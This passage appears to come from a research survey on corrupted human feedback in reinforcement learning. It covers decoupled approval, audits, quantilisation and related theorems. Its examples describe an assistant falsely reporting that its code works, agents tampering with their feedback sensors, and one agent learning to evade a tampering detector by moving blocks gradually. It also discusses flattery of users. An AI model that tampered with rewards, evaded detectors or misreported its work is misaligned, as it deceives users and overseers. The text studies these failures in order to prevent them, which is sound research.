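Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. An example with two states shows why. A coding assistant has made a change and either listed its known problems (state A) or reported that everything works (state B). Users always reject the change in A and accept it in B, so the observed rewards are 0 and 1.

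One explanation is that the users are right. Another is that the change in A is good and the one in B is broken, but users are put off by A's list of problems and misled by B's report. In that case, the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. Always choosing B earns 1 per step under the first explanation and 0 under the second, and always choosing A does the reverse. Choosing each half the time earns an average of 0.5 per step under both, and no policy can guarantee more. The general proof pairs every possible true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), using a corruption function that makes the observed rewards identical.

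Collecting more acceptances in state B would not help, because they are equally likely under both explanations. Random noise, by contrast, averages out if it reverses fewer than half of responses. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) even allows an adversary to replace some rewards with arbitrary numbers, but it assumes that each reward has a fixed chance of being genuine, so the learner sees some genuine rewards in every state. That assumption may not hold in state B, where every response could be wrong.

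A learner that treats acceptances as evidence about the reward, instead of as the reward itself, can still do badly when the signal is corrupted. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with at most two corrupt states in which such a learner has nearly the worst possible regret, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. An assistance game can similarly go wrong if its user model is inaccurate.

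### Feedback from outside the situation

Suppose the developer knows that at most one of the two states is corrupt. The observed rewards then rule out only the complete reversal. Both changes could still be bad, both could be good, or the users could be right. Now suppose the assistant also gets opinions of B from people in state A and of A from people in state B. If both groups say that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, the users must be right, since any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

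Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that it lets a learner find the true reward if feedback about every state is available either from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt, since the majority is then always right. For a coding assistant, a safe state might be a review by someone who runs the code without having read the assistant's report.

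Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the policy generates two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other. Training changes the probability of only the scored action.

Suppose a useful action deserves a score of 1, and a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and the useful action gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent instead carries out the tampering action half the time, regardless of which action the supervisor is scoring, tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores. The useful action then gets 6 on average and tampering gets 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

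Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could also push the blocks that recorded its feedback.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
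| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector stopped 98% of episodes with an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in this experiment was a program with accurate information about which actions led to more apples. The theory also assumes that tampering distorts the scores of all actions equally. Decoupling could therefore help if an assistant puts users in a good mood or tires them out, because either would affect their opinion of every draft. It would not help with a false claim in a draft, since whoever scores that draft reads the same claim.

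### Independent raters and random audits

Asking several people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose three raters each misjudge a suggestion 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If the same misleading comments fool all three, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

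Raters also need a reason to answer honestly. Peer prediction rewards people for answers that help predict what others say, so it works without a known correct answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy if the pool of raters is large and their prior beliefs are representative. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes giving raters more influence or payment over time for truthful feedback. Such schemes suit paid raters better than people using an assistant for their own tasks, such as writing an email.

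A random audit can measure how often users' acceptances are wrong. Suppose experts check 400 accepted suggestions chosen at random and find serious faults in 80. The share of all accepted suggestions with serious faults is then probably between 16% and 24%, even if users have accepted millions. The sample has to be random because checking only the suggestions that users complain about would miss the faults they overlook. The experts also have to recognise the faults, and the assistant must not be able to tell which suggestions they will check.

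Audits can also show which feedback to examine more closely. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) analyses feedback that is biased only in certain contexts, and proves that if those contexts are known, a learner can reduce its expected loss to a chosen level by concentrating its questions there. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how individual pieces of feedback affect a reward model, and finds that these estimates can help detect complex biases in labelled data. The method still needs some trusted examples to measure the reward model against.

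*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a way to check users' reliability during normal use. Users compare answers from two models, one known to be better, and the developer gives more weight to people who tend to choose the better model's answers. The developer could then identify careless users without planting errors in their work. But this method would also penalise people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style, and could miss someone who is insincere about only one subject.

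### Separate models

Giving each user a separate model removes the incentive to exaggerate feedback in order to outweigh other users, and poisoned feedback then affects only the person who gave it. CIPHER gets both benefits by keeping a written description of each user's preferences. But users still have reason to exaggerate when training their own assistants, and an assistant can still learn to flatter its user.

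Complete separation also leaves each model with much less data. If the developer combines personal models with a shared one to make up for this, the protection is incomplete. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows that any participant in such a system can bias the shared model towards one that suits them. Because honest users also disagree, the developer can't assume that unusual feedback is an attack.

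### Limits on optimisation pressure

When better feedback isn't available, a developer can make the assistant optimise less strongly for its reward. Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The learner chooses at random among all options whose observed reward is above a threshold δ, instead of always choosing the highest. Suppose 1,000 possible drafts score above the threshold, and only the highest-scoring one deceives the user. A learner that maximises the score always picks that draft, while a quantiliser picks it 0.1% of the time.

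A higher threshold gives better observed rewards but leaves fewer good options to outnumber the corrupt ones. Let f be the largest possible share of corrupt states. If the learner can reach any state and stay there, and at least a share 1 − δ of states have an observed reward of δ or more, its average true reward is at least

δ(1 − f / (1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of corrupt states. It guarantees a true reward of (1 − √f)², which is about 0.94 if 0.1% of states are corrupt but only 0.25 if 25% are.

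Everitt and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning with quantilisers on a grid with one corrupt square, which appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good squares worth 0.9. With four good squares, Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt one and earned an average true reward of 0.009, while quantilisers earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With one good square, the quantilisers earned between 0.05 and 0.38, and the results varied a lot between runs.

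Misra and colleagues also limit optimisation when they train on edit cost, by penalising the model for moving away from the original. Meta limits it by keeping a new model's win rate below 65% on a reward model trained on user traffic. Neither limit has the guarantee that Everitt and colleagues prove for quantilisation, and that guarantee depends on corrupt options being rare. If flattery makes users more likely to accept almost any draft, most of the drafts above a high threshold will contain it, and choosing among them at random will not avoid it.
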